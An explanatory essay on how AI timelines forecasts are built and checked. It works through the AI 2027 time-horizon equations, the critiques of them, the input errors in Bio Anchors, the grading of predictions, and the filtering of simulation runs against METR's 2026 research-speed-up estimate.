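The model used 80% time horizons. The forecasters set the starting horizon, H0, to 15 minutes and the time the first doubling takes, T, to 4.5 months. They set α, the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last, to 0.1, so the second doubling takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6.

Lifland and Jurkovic described this rule in words, and titotal worked out the equation it implies:

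1. The time t needed for n doublings is T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² and so on, for n terms. This is a geometric series, and its sum is t = T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α.
2. Rearranging gives (1 − α)ⁿ = 1 − αt/T, so n = ln(1 − αt/T)/ln(1 − α).
3. After n doublings the horizon is H0 × 2ⁿ. Substituting for n gives the curve:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With the forecasters' values, the horizon after t months is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). The exponent is negative, so the horizon grows as the term in brackets shrinks. When t reaches T/α, which is 45 months here, that term is zero and the horizon is infinite. The doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 45 months. The formula stops making sense after that, and when titotal used it to calculate the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number.

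The curve isn't necessarily wrong just because it reaches infinity. titotal accepted that it could be a fair approximation over a short period, and the simulation stops using the curve once the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder.

In this formula, t counts months of progress at the 2024 pace. The full model also assumes that AI speeds up research, so a month of progress takes less than a calendar month. Even its "exponential" option therefore grows faster than exponentially in calendar time, which the forecasters clarified in their write-up after titotal complained. The examples below leave out this speedup.

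Lifland's median for the horizon a superhuman coder needs was ten working years of 2,000 hours each. Jurkovic's was 1.5 working months, or about 250 hours. These are the months needed to reach each threshold from 15 minutes:

| Curve | 250 hours (10 doublings) | Ten working years (16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 29 | 37 |
| Exponential | 45 | 73 |
| Slower | 71 | 168 |

Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one, which is 80 times as long, adds only about 8 months on the faster curve. With a threshold of ten working years, switching from the faster curve to the exponential adds 36 months. Matching that delay by changing T alone would mean raising it from 4.5 months to 8.9, almost the top of the forecasters' 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Switching from the faster curve to the slower one adds 131 months, more than varying T across that whole range does on either the faster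 curve or the exponential.

The result also depends on α. If α is 5%, the horizon reaches ten working years after 51 months and becomes infinite after 90. If α is 15%, it reaches ten working years after 28 months and becomes infinite after 30.

When Lifland replaced the fixed 10% with a range in May 2025, the model's median moved by only about a month. α could still matter, because higher and lower values move the date in opposite directions, so they can widen the forecast a lot without moving its median.

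### Changing the starting horizon

The date when the horizon becomes infinite, T/α, does not depend on the starting horizon. If the horizon starts a thousand times lower, at about one second, an exponential takes another 45 months to reach ten working years, while the faster curve takes only 5 more months.

A Reddit user tested this on the forecasters' code by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years on the exponential but only 8 months on the faster curve.

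Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that this test changes one input when it should change two. They think doublings get easier because AI becomes more capable rather than because time passes. An AI with a much shorter horizon should therefore be earlier on the same curve, where doublings take longer.

By the formula, a curve with a doubling time of 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon has a doubling time of about 12.9 months at a horizon a thousand times shorter. Starting there adds 84 months to the forecast instead of 5.

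This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it means that nobody should change H0 without also changing T. Users who aren't told this will get misleading results if they change one input at a time. Under this reply, the measured doubling time also still has most of the influence. If forecasters know today's doubling time but have the horizon wrong by a factor of ten, the faster curve's date hardly changes.

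### Why longer tasks might get relatively easier

Lifland and Kokotajlo give two main reasons to expect growth faster than exponential. Both depend on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, as METR does, rather than by something deeper, such as the number of steps.

The first reason is that an AI much better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. It would only need to succeed often enough at tasks people can do. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. METR made the same argument in its original time horizon paper.

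This would fail if the AI's success rate kept falling as tasks got longer and eventually dropped below 80%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this possible but think the rate is substantially more likely to rise with task length or level off above 80%. Lifland supports this with a thought experiment about human programmers working 100 times faster. A programmer with a 2% chance of completing a task would have an 87% chance if the extra speed allowed 100 independent attempts and the programmer could recognise a success.

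The second reason is that very long tasks depend on more general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, and each piece helps with only a few tasks. To go from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks, an AI mostly needs to get better at planning, splitting up work and correcting mistakes. Those skills help with nearly every long task, so improving at them should help the AI with many at once.

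titotal doubted that this applies to language models. They learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far more tutorials and worked solutions for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur who follows tutorials might manage a one-week job, but a one-year job often needs somebody with years of experience.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that software engineering tasks an AI can easily check may already be in the faster regime. The AI can keep finding and fixing its own mistakes on these tasks, so beyond some task length each doubling is easier than the last. On many other tasks, AIs have poorer judgement and struggle to notice their mistakes. A single value of α for all coding may therefore be too simple.

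These arguments make it plausible that the curve eventually bends upwards, but they give little indication of when. A claim about 1,000-year tasks doesn't establish how the curve behaves for tasks of 15 minutes to a few months, where much of the forecast takes place. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial between weeks and months. If the horizon grows exponentially until it reaches one working month, and each doubling after that takes 10% less time than the one before, reaching ten working years would take about 65 months. That is much closer to the exponential's 73 months than to the faster curve's 37.

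The May 2025 update moved in this direction by making the faster curve more likely to start as the horizon lengthened. The curve applied from the start in 25% of runs and began at some point in about 90%. This change alone moved the median 5 months later. titotal objected that recent data could no longer support the faster curve if it started later, since the model now usually assumed that growth was still exponential. That is true, but the forecasters were relying mainly on the conceptual arguments, which are stronger for longer tasks.

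Nobody has measured α, so Lifland tried to estimate it without seeing how his answers would affect the forecast. He compared how hard it would be for AI to go from one-hour to four-hour tasks, from one-week to four-week tasks, and from one-year to four-year tasks. Comparing the first two steps implied that each doubling of task length takes 7% less effort than the last. Comparing the second and third implied 30% less.

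So his intuition didn't match a curve with a constant α. The forecasters tried other equations but found no similarly simple one that fitted better. They kept the same equation for their next model, with a median α of 8%, partly because 30% fitted the past poorly. Lifland didn't consider his estimates strong evidence.

### Running the model backwards

A backcast runs a model backwards from the present to see whether it reproduces the known past. titotal backcast the part of the model that describes how much AI speeds up research. Running it back to 2022 gave a research speed of about 0.6, which implied that progress in 2025 was roughly two-thirds faster than in 2022. In the same write-up, Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

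A speed below 1 also makes no sense if 1 means research without AI, because it implies that early AI tools slowed researchers down. titotal calculated that the equation could give a speed of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if a superhuman coder sped up research by a factor of 1.17, whereas Lifland's median estimate was 8.5.

Lifland and Kokotajlo traced the problem to a bug. The code made the speed-up itself grow exponentially, from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland had meant to apply exponential growth to (speed-up − 1), as the three-input model later did for coding uplift. The two versions agree at both ends and differ everywhere else:

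| Progress from the start to a superhuman coder | Speed-up in the published code | Speed-up Lifland intended |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (before the start) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Both versions used the same inputs, 1.1 and 8.5, so checking the inputs alone would not have revealed the bug. Fixing it made the model's median date 9 months later. The corrected curve also came close to six people's estimates of past speed-ups. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were two of the six, gathered the estimates before running the new backcast. The match is only weak support for the curve, because nobody had measured those speed-ups.

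The bug also affected which time horizon curve seemed to fit the past. In the published version, the exponential's backcast looked decent and the faster curve's looked poor. After the fix, the faster curve fitted well, while the exponential missed the three earliest AI models but did better from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that the good fit was largely luck, because they hadn't run a backcast before publishing.

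A backcast tests all of a model's equations together. A poor result shows that something is wrong but not which equation is at fault, and a good result can come from two errors that cancel. The forecasters also argued against relying too heavily on backcasts here, because the time horizon data come from a single noisy trend that joins three different sets of tasks. They gave less weight to the oldest AI models, whose horizons of a few seconds came from a different kind of test. This is reasonable, but the choice of data can then also determine which curve looks best.

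Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that they should have looked more closely at the paths their simulations took. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the forecasters' own, moved the time horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters kept the faster curve and said they should have given it a weight of more than 45%.

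### Different futures from the same data

Time horizons are themselves estimates. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes an alternative to METR's exponential reading, describes METR's method in two steps. METR first models each AI's chance of completing a task as:

p = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and it equals one half when t = h. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons plotted against the AIs' release dates. A straight line on that scale is an exponential curve, so this second step assumes the trend is exponential.

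The first step also involves a modelling choice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduced METR's plot from public results on 228 software tasks, then criticised it by fitting different statistical models to the same data.

METR's plot had only 11 points when titotal wrote the critique. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the forecasters' faster curve without automation, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%. The other also sped up over time but never became infinite. Both curves fitted the points about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. titotal agreed with METR's decision not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential to so few points.

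titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and noted when they would reach the forecasters' two thresholds:

| Story | 1.5 working months | Ten working years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at the 2024–25 rate, and each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The forecasters' faster curve, with automation and Jurkovic's median inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
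| Exponential growth at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually but stays finite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal did not endorse any of these curves or consider them equally likely. The ten-hour limit in the last one was arbitrary. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with the general point and said they liked this part of the critique.

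More data has helped settle the recent doubling time but not the curve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's updated estimates that 50% time horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and have doubled every 131 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days). The forecasters' guess of 4.5 months, or about 137 days, therefore describes the recent rate well.

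The difference between the two periods could mean that doublings keep getting shorter, as on the faster curve, or that growth switched once to a faster exponential. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards a temporary speed-up. Progress had also accelerated on other benchmarks, where he had no reason to expect a faster-than-exponential trend. AI companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success, and could not keep expanding it at the same pace. He still thought it possible that the horizon was starting to shoot upwards.

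### Carrying the guess into later models

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 kept the faster curve but applied it to effective compute instead of months of progress. Each doubling of the time horizon needed a smaller proportional increase in effective compute than the last. The new model also simulated the years since 2012, so users could compare its path with past events as well as future ones.

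With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gave a median of 2029 for an Automated Coder. When he switched to an exponential curve and kept everything else the same, the median moved 5 years later, to 2034. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that his own median moved less than a third as far, from late 2029 to mid-2028, after three months of new evidence and changes to the model.

Kokotajlo also tried the exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months and got a date of 2030, which removed most of the 5-year difference. Keeping the other inputs fixed shows the effect of the equation alone, while adjusting them shows how far two forecasters would disagree if each had tried to match the same recent data. Kokotajlo was also unsure whether to keep the same threshold for an Automated Coder, since changing the curve changed how he interpreted a long time horizon.

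The group's later switch to coding uplift made this choice matter less, largely because fewer doublings are left:

| Forecast | Doublings left | Each takes 10% less time | All take the same time | Each takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, from 15 minutes to ten working years | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |
| Coding uplift, from 2x to 20x | 4.25 | 18 months | 21 months | 25 months |

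Making each doubling 10% shorter than the one before halves the time horizon forecast but shortens the uplift forecast by only 15%. This lower sensitivity is an advantage of the three-input model, though it depends on the guesses for U and A. The full August model also still uses a guessed curve for the share of coding that AI can do.

### Reporting rival curves

A modeller who has to guess a curve should first work out how the equation behaves outside the range of interest. A few minutes with the formula for H(t) would have revealed that it goes to infinity at 45 months and that the starting horizon has little effect. Running the equation backwards before publishing is also worthwhile, since Lifland and Kokotajlo said this would have exposed their bug.

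The modeller should then run several curves that informed people could defend. For a growth trend, these normally include a plain exponential, one or two faster curves and one that slows down. Each curve should have inputs that suit it, fitted to the same data where possible. A second set of runs, with all shared inputs held fixed, will show the effect of the equation alone.

Readers need the forecast from each curve before they see a combined one. With a ten-year threshold, Lifland's weights and the central values give a 45% chance of 37 months, a 45% chance of 73 and a 10% chance of 168. The median is 73 months, and the average is 66, which matches none of the three curves. If Lifland had given the faster curve 51% and the exponential 39%, the median would be 37 months. In a full simulation, the ranges of the other inputs would smooth out this jump, but the weights would still have a large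 effect.

The weights are guesses too, so the modeller should publish and explain them, and let readers change them. As with ranges, it helps to choose the weights before seeing the dates. If a small change in the weights moves the combined forecast by years, the modeller should present the separate dates as the main result. The modeller can also look for another quantity fewer doublings away from the milestone.

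## Checking guesses against past and new data

New data lets a modeller check many guesses after publication. It makes sense to start by comparing each guessed input with later measurements of the same quantity, because two wrong inputs can still produce a decent overall forecast if their errors cancel. The modeller can then compare the model's early predictions with events, which also tests the equations. Finally, the modeller can discard the simulated runs that don't match what happened and make a new forecast from the rest.

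### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast usually called biological anchors, or Bio Anchors. It put AGI around the 2050s and became the best-known AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

Cotra estimated how much computation training an AGI would take and how fast the effective compute available for training would grow. The forecast date is when the available compute reaches the required amount. Nobody knew the required amount, so Cotra based several guesses on biology and gave each a weight. Some started from the computing capacity of the human brain, with different assumptions about how far ahead the AI would have to plan. Another was the total computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history.

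Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at the forecast and puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the time needed to close that gap is:

Years = 12/log₁₀(g)

Cotra assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6x a year, which gives 22 years. According to later data, it grew about 10.7x a year, which gives 12 years. Cotra's own dates were later than this simple formula implies because her growth rates fell over time, but the formula is good enough to show which input caused the error.

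### Tracing the error to one input

The later data come from a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's model, and in a related one by Tom Davidson, with estimates from Epoch AI. Both forecasters were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. They left out the length of training runs, in effect assuming it would stay the same. The main error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra assumed would make training 1.3x more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 3x.

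Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a leading model from 2012. The 2019 model needed about 1/44 as much as AlexNet. The requirement had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7x a year.

Cotra thought the rate Hernandez and Brown had measured was too fast for AGI. Researchers could work directly on narrow benchmarks but not yet on an AGI, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. So she lengthened the halving time. A rate of 1.3x a year corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months, twice what Hernandez and Brown had measured.

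She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She also expected many readers to want a different number.

It would be easy to blame the whole error on her adjustment, but the measurement caused more of it. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 shows that Cotra had physical computation growing about 2.8x a year, compared with 3.6x in Epoch AI's data. Correcting the inputs one after another gives:

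| Inputs | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 22 |
| Algorithmic progress at the measured 1.7x | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress at 3x | 13 |
| Physical computation at 3.6x as well | 12 |

Removing Cotra's judgement makes the forecast about four years earlier, and replacing the AlexNet measurement with a better one makes it another five years earlier. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced AI models still had plenty of room for improvement. Hernandez and Brown measured real progress, but it was a poor proxy for the input Cotra needed.

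Critics at the time paid more attention to the strange-looking anchors, which turned out to matter much less. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result. This is because a tenfold error in the formula's required computation moves the date by less than two years at Cotra's growth rate. An error in the growth rate, however, affects every year of the forecast.

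### Crox's re-run and Hobbhahn's warning

Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model extended Cotra's approach with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was 2030. The better inputs therefore moved the date by 13 years, compared with 10 for the feedback loop.

Astral Codex Ten counts it in the model's favour that 2030 matches what forecasters now think. This is fairly weak support, because some agreement is to be expected when today's forecasters use much of the same data on computation and algorithms. Crox's re-run does show that the old equations, with corrected inputs, no longer give a date in the 2040s or 2050s.

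Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned about this part of Bio Anchors roughly two years after it came out. He correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model understated the uncertainty because it used single fixed values for important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency and the price of computation.

Using a range for algorithmic progress would have changed Cotra's forecast a lot. With a range of 1.1x to 3x a year and everything else the same, the simple formula would have given 13 to 25 years. Her actual forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. She had published tools that let readers change the inputs, but readers first had to suspect that this input was wrong.

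### Asking what the same method would have given earlier

A later objection to another of Cotra's guesses required no new data. She estimated that the machine learning algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 300 times) worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparisons between technology and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves.

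In a reply shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, reader David Schneider-Joseph says that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

That is a problem because algorithms improve, so a method that gives the same answer in 2000, 2020 and 2040 can be right for at most one of those years. Even at Cotra's own rate of 1.3x a year, algorithms become 190 times more efficient over 20 years, a gain almost as large as the whole gap she was estimating. At 3x a year, they improve more than a billionfold.

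This shows that the comparisons were poor evidence for the figure of 300 times in 2020, though the figure could still be right. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it. A modeller can apply the same test to any input that should change over time, by asking what the method would have produced ten years ago. U, the current coding uplift, passes because the surveys and experiments behind it produce different results as AI improves.

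### Grading the predictions in AI 2027

The second check is to compare predictions with events. It works best when a forecast makes many specific predictions, as *AI 2027* did. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded those predictions by pace. A score of 1x means that a quantity changed as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5x means half as fast.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, so the gain was only about a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion around October 2025 instead of in June, as the scenario had predicted. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

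Time horizon is harder to grade because the forecasters published a graph with an error in it. Progress ran at 0.66x the pace of the curve on the graph, but at 1.04x the pace of a typical run of the model behind it. Forecasters who want to be graded fairly later should save the model's output as well as the graph.

The overall score depends on how the average is taken. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, which is the basis for the headline figure of 65%. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider worse indicators. By August 2026, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at about 70% to 90%.

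Dividing the scenario's timetable by the pace of progress relative to it turns the grade into a forecast. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and described AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 90%, it would happen from early 2027 to spring 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff numbers to slow, so they moved their 65% forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

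The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are not directly related to what AI can do in the real world. The score for AI's uplift to research and development was only 17%. Second Thoughts had put the revenue of leading AI companies at 80% of the prediction, but a reply from the *AI 2027* side pointed out that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

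The objection is a good one for anyone forecasting the automation of coding, since uplift is the category closest to it. But the 17% is unreliable too. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that uplift looks so far behind mainly because they lowered their estimate of what it had been in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start. Nobody had measured either number well, so this part of the grading compares two guesses.

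### Changing the inputs by hand

When data contradicts an input, the obvious response is to change the input. *Q1 2026 timelines update* describes how the AI Futures Project did this in April 2026, when its model still relied on time horizons. METR had published a new version of its time horizon data with a faster trend, and newly tested AI models had stayed on that trend. So Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

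Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, from three working years to one, because of how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. That impression is some evidence, but the new estimate is still a guess.

The two changes also differ in size. Suppose the horizon is one hour and grows exponentially. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes about 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 50 months at 4. Lowering the threshold to one working year then cuts the 50 months to 44. The shorter doubling time, which is the better-supported change, therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the total reduction. Consistent with this, Lifland's median moved by about a year and a half, from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the update lists no change to his threshold. Kokotajlo's moved by a similar amount.

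One drawback of changing inputs by hand is that a single observation usually bears on several inputs. If coding uplift turns out higher than a model predicted, it may have started higher or grown faster than the model assumed. The modeller has to decide how much of the difference to attribute to each.

### Keeping only the runs that match

Filtering lets the simulation divide it instead:

1. Run the model many times, drawing every input from its original range.
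2. Record what each run gives for a quantity that somebody has since observed.
3. Discard the runs that are too far from the observation.
4. Take the new forecast, and the new range for each input, from the runs that are left.

Here is an invented example. A model has AI speeding up progress by some factor, and (speed-up − 1) grows exponentially. The milestone arrives when progress is 7.4 times as fast as it would be without AI. The modeller has done 1,000 runs, which for simplicity fall into five groups:

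| Runs | Speed-up in May | Doubling time in months | Speed-up in November | Months from November to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.05x | 1.5 | 1.8x | 4.5 |
| 14 | 1.1x | 2 | 1.8x | 6 |
| 10 | 1.2x | 3 | 1.8x | 9 |
| 260 | 1.2x | 6 | 1.4x | 24 |
| 700 | 1.1x | 6 | 1.2x | 30 |

The median over all 1,000 runs is 30 months. If researchers observe a speed-up of 1.8x in November, only the first 40 runs match it, and their median is 6 months.

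This is a simple form of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence. Before the observation, a doubling time of 1.5 months had a probability of 16/1,000, or 1.6%. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the chance of seeing 1.8x if the doubling time is 1.5 months, which is 100% in this model, and divides by the overall chance of seeing 1.8x, which is 4%:

1.6% × 100%/4% = 40%

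Counting gives the same answer, because 16 of the 40 surviving runs have that doubling time. In Bayesian terms, the original ranges are the prior and the surviving runs are the posterior.

Suppose the researchers then find that the speed-up in May was 1.2x. Only 10 of the 40 runs also match this figure, and they take 9 months. Most of the 40 runs started close to 1x in May and then rose steeply. Evidence that AI was already helping more in May makes the forecast later, because it means that growth since then was less steep.

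### What METR estimated in November

The AI Futures Project filtered its full model in this way in November 2026, using an estimate from METR. METR had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took about two and a half full-time people, who did about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

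METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not be surprising. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

Of these numbers, the closest to a measurement is a fit to Anthropic's capability index, whose scores had grown 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. That interval doesn't account for the choice of method. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from other developers gave 1.4x. To explain the 1.4x figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

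The overall figure of about 2x is METR's judgement after also seeing the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The 80% is a guess. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

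Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80% and argues that the share is below 50%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, so if AI made them more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

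Part of this disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made it more useful, AI is still an indirect cause of the acceleration. The distinction matters for a forecast because computing power costs money and takes time to build.

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7x as fast as it would otherwise be. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. If progress is 1.9x as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's part is 0.72, for a speed-up of 1.72x. The same calculation with other defensible figures gives a wide range:

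| Total acceleration | AI's share 45% | AI's share 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x (central fit) | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 2.8x (top of the confidence interval) | 1.8x | 2.4x |

### How the forecast moved to February 2027

A speed-up of 1.7x was far more than the AI Futures Project had expected. Even the most aggressive of its forecasters' model-based distributions from August, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November.

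Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Mowshowitz thought they should have expected it, because six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5x.

Lifland and colleagues left the model and its input ranges unchanged and selected the runs that matched 1.7x. In these runs, the median date for reaching a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029.

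When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the forecast moved later, for the same reason as in the invented example. A rise from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November is fast, but slower than the rise in the typical run that matched only the November figure.

The forecasters also extended several trends directly rather than simply adopting February 2027 as their own view. The trend in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, pointed to July or September 2027. Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work pointed to mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks AI had automated pointed to late 2027. Overall, all the forecasters thought the milestone would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change, so these methods are less independent than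 their agreement suggests.

### When filtering misleads

Filtering can leave very few runs. In the invented example, the two observations together leave 10 out of 1,000, which is too few for a 90% range. At that rate, the modeller needs 100,000 runs to keep 1,000. Even with enough runs, when an observation falls in the top few per cent of a model's range, the new forecast depends on how the modeller shaped the far end of each input's distribution, which is usually the part they thought about least.

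The observation may also be partly a guess, as METR's 80% was. A modeller can allow for this by weighting each run instead of keeping or discarding it. In the invented example, suppose that researchers would be a fifth as likely to report 1.8x if the true speed-up were 1.4x, and a twentieth as likely if it were 1.2x. The 260 runs at 1.4x then count as 52, and the 700 runs at 1.2x count as 35. The 40 fast runs make up 31% of the total weight, and the median is 24 months instead of 6. This difference comes entirely from how much the modeller trusts the reported 1.8x.

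Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a forecaster has already shortened a doubling time because of a staff survey, using that survey to filter the runs counts it again. The ranges should date from before the new data came in, as Lifland and colleagues' did.

The most serious limit of filtering is that it can only choose among the futures the equations allow. If the equations are wrong, the surviving runs are the ones whose inputs best compensate for the error. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, although the unreleased models make this reading hard to maintain. A forecasting model that doesn't allow jumps would have to treat a jump as rapid growth and project that growth forward.

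A big surprise is a reason to suspect a model's equations. Suppose a modeller had thought there was a 10% chance that the equations were wrong in a way that made a 1.7x speed-up 40% likely, and that the speed-up was 4% likely if the equations were right. Seeing 1.7x would then raise the chance that the equations are wrong in that way from 10% to 53%. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had failed, in both the inputs and the equations, but could not reach strong conclusions.

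One way to test the surviving runs is to see what else they imply. In the median run that matched 1.7x, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely by itself, to the most important parts of training a model. Both can be true, since taste is only one of the skills required, but together they give some reason to doubt a date as early as February 2027.

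### Checking the three-input model

The November evidence is also relevant to the guesses for U and D. Cotra estimated how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and training computation, so algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used 2x to 3x. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, the speed-up of labour is the square of this, or 4x to 9x. Cotra then raised the estimate to perhaps 10x because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

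Kokotajlo's August guess of 2x for coding uplift looks low next to that, even though it covers only coding and was for three months earlier. But the squaring assumes that Anthropic did not increase its researchers' computing power to match, and Tadepalli questions that assumption. Under Greenblatt's formula, making algorithms improve 2.5x as fast requires a labour speed-up of 5.3x if computing power for experiments stays the same, and 2.5x if it grows in proportion.

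Cotra also reports that Anthropic staff informally put their uplift from internal models at about 12x, compared with 4x in the April survey. AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1, so it rose from 3 to 11, or about 1.9 doublings in six or seven months. The resulting doubling time of 3.2 to 3.7 months is close to Kokotajlo's figure of 3.5 months before his last adjustment. Informal reports and a survey may not be comparable, so this is a reason to reconsider the adjustment but doesn't prove it wrong.

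A repeat survey of the same staff would be a better test. Under the three-input model, AI's contribution should grow 2.3-fold over six months if D is 5 months, 3.3-fold if it is 3.5 months, and 8-fold if it is 2 months.

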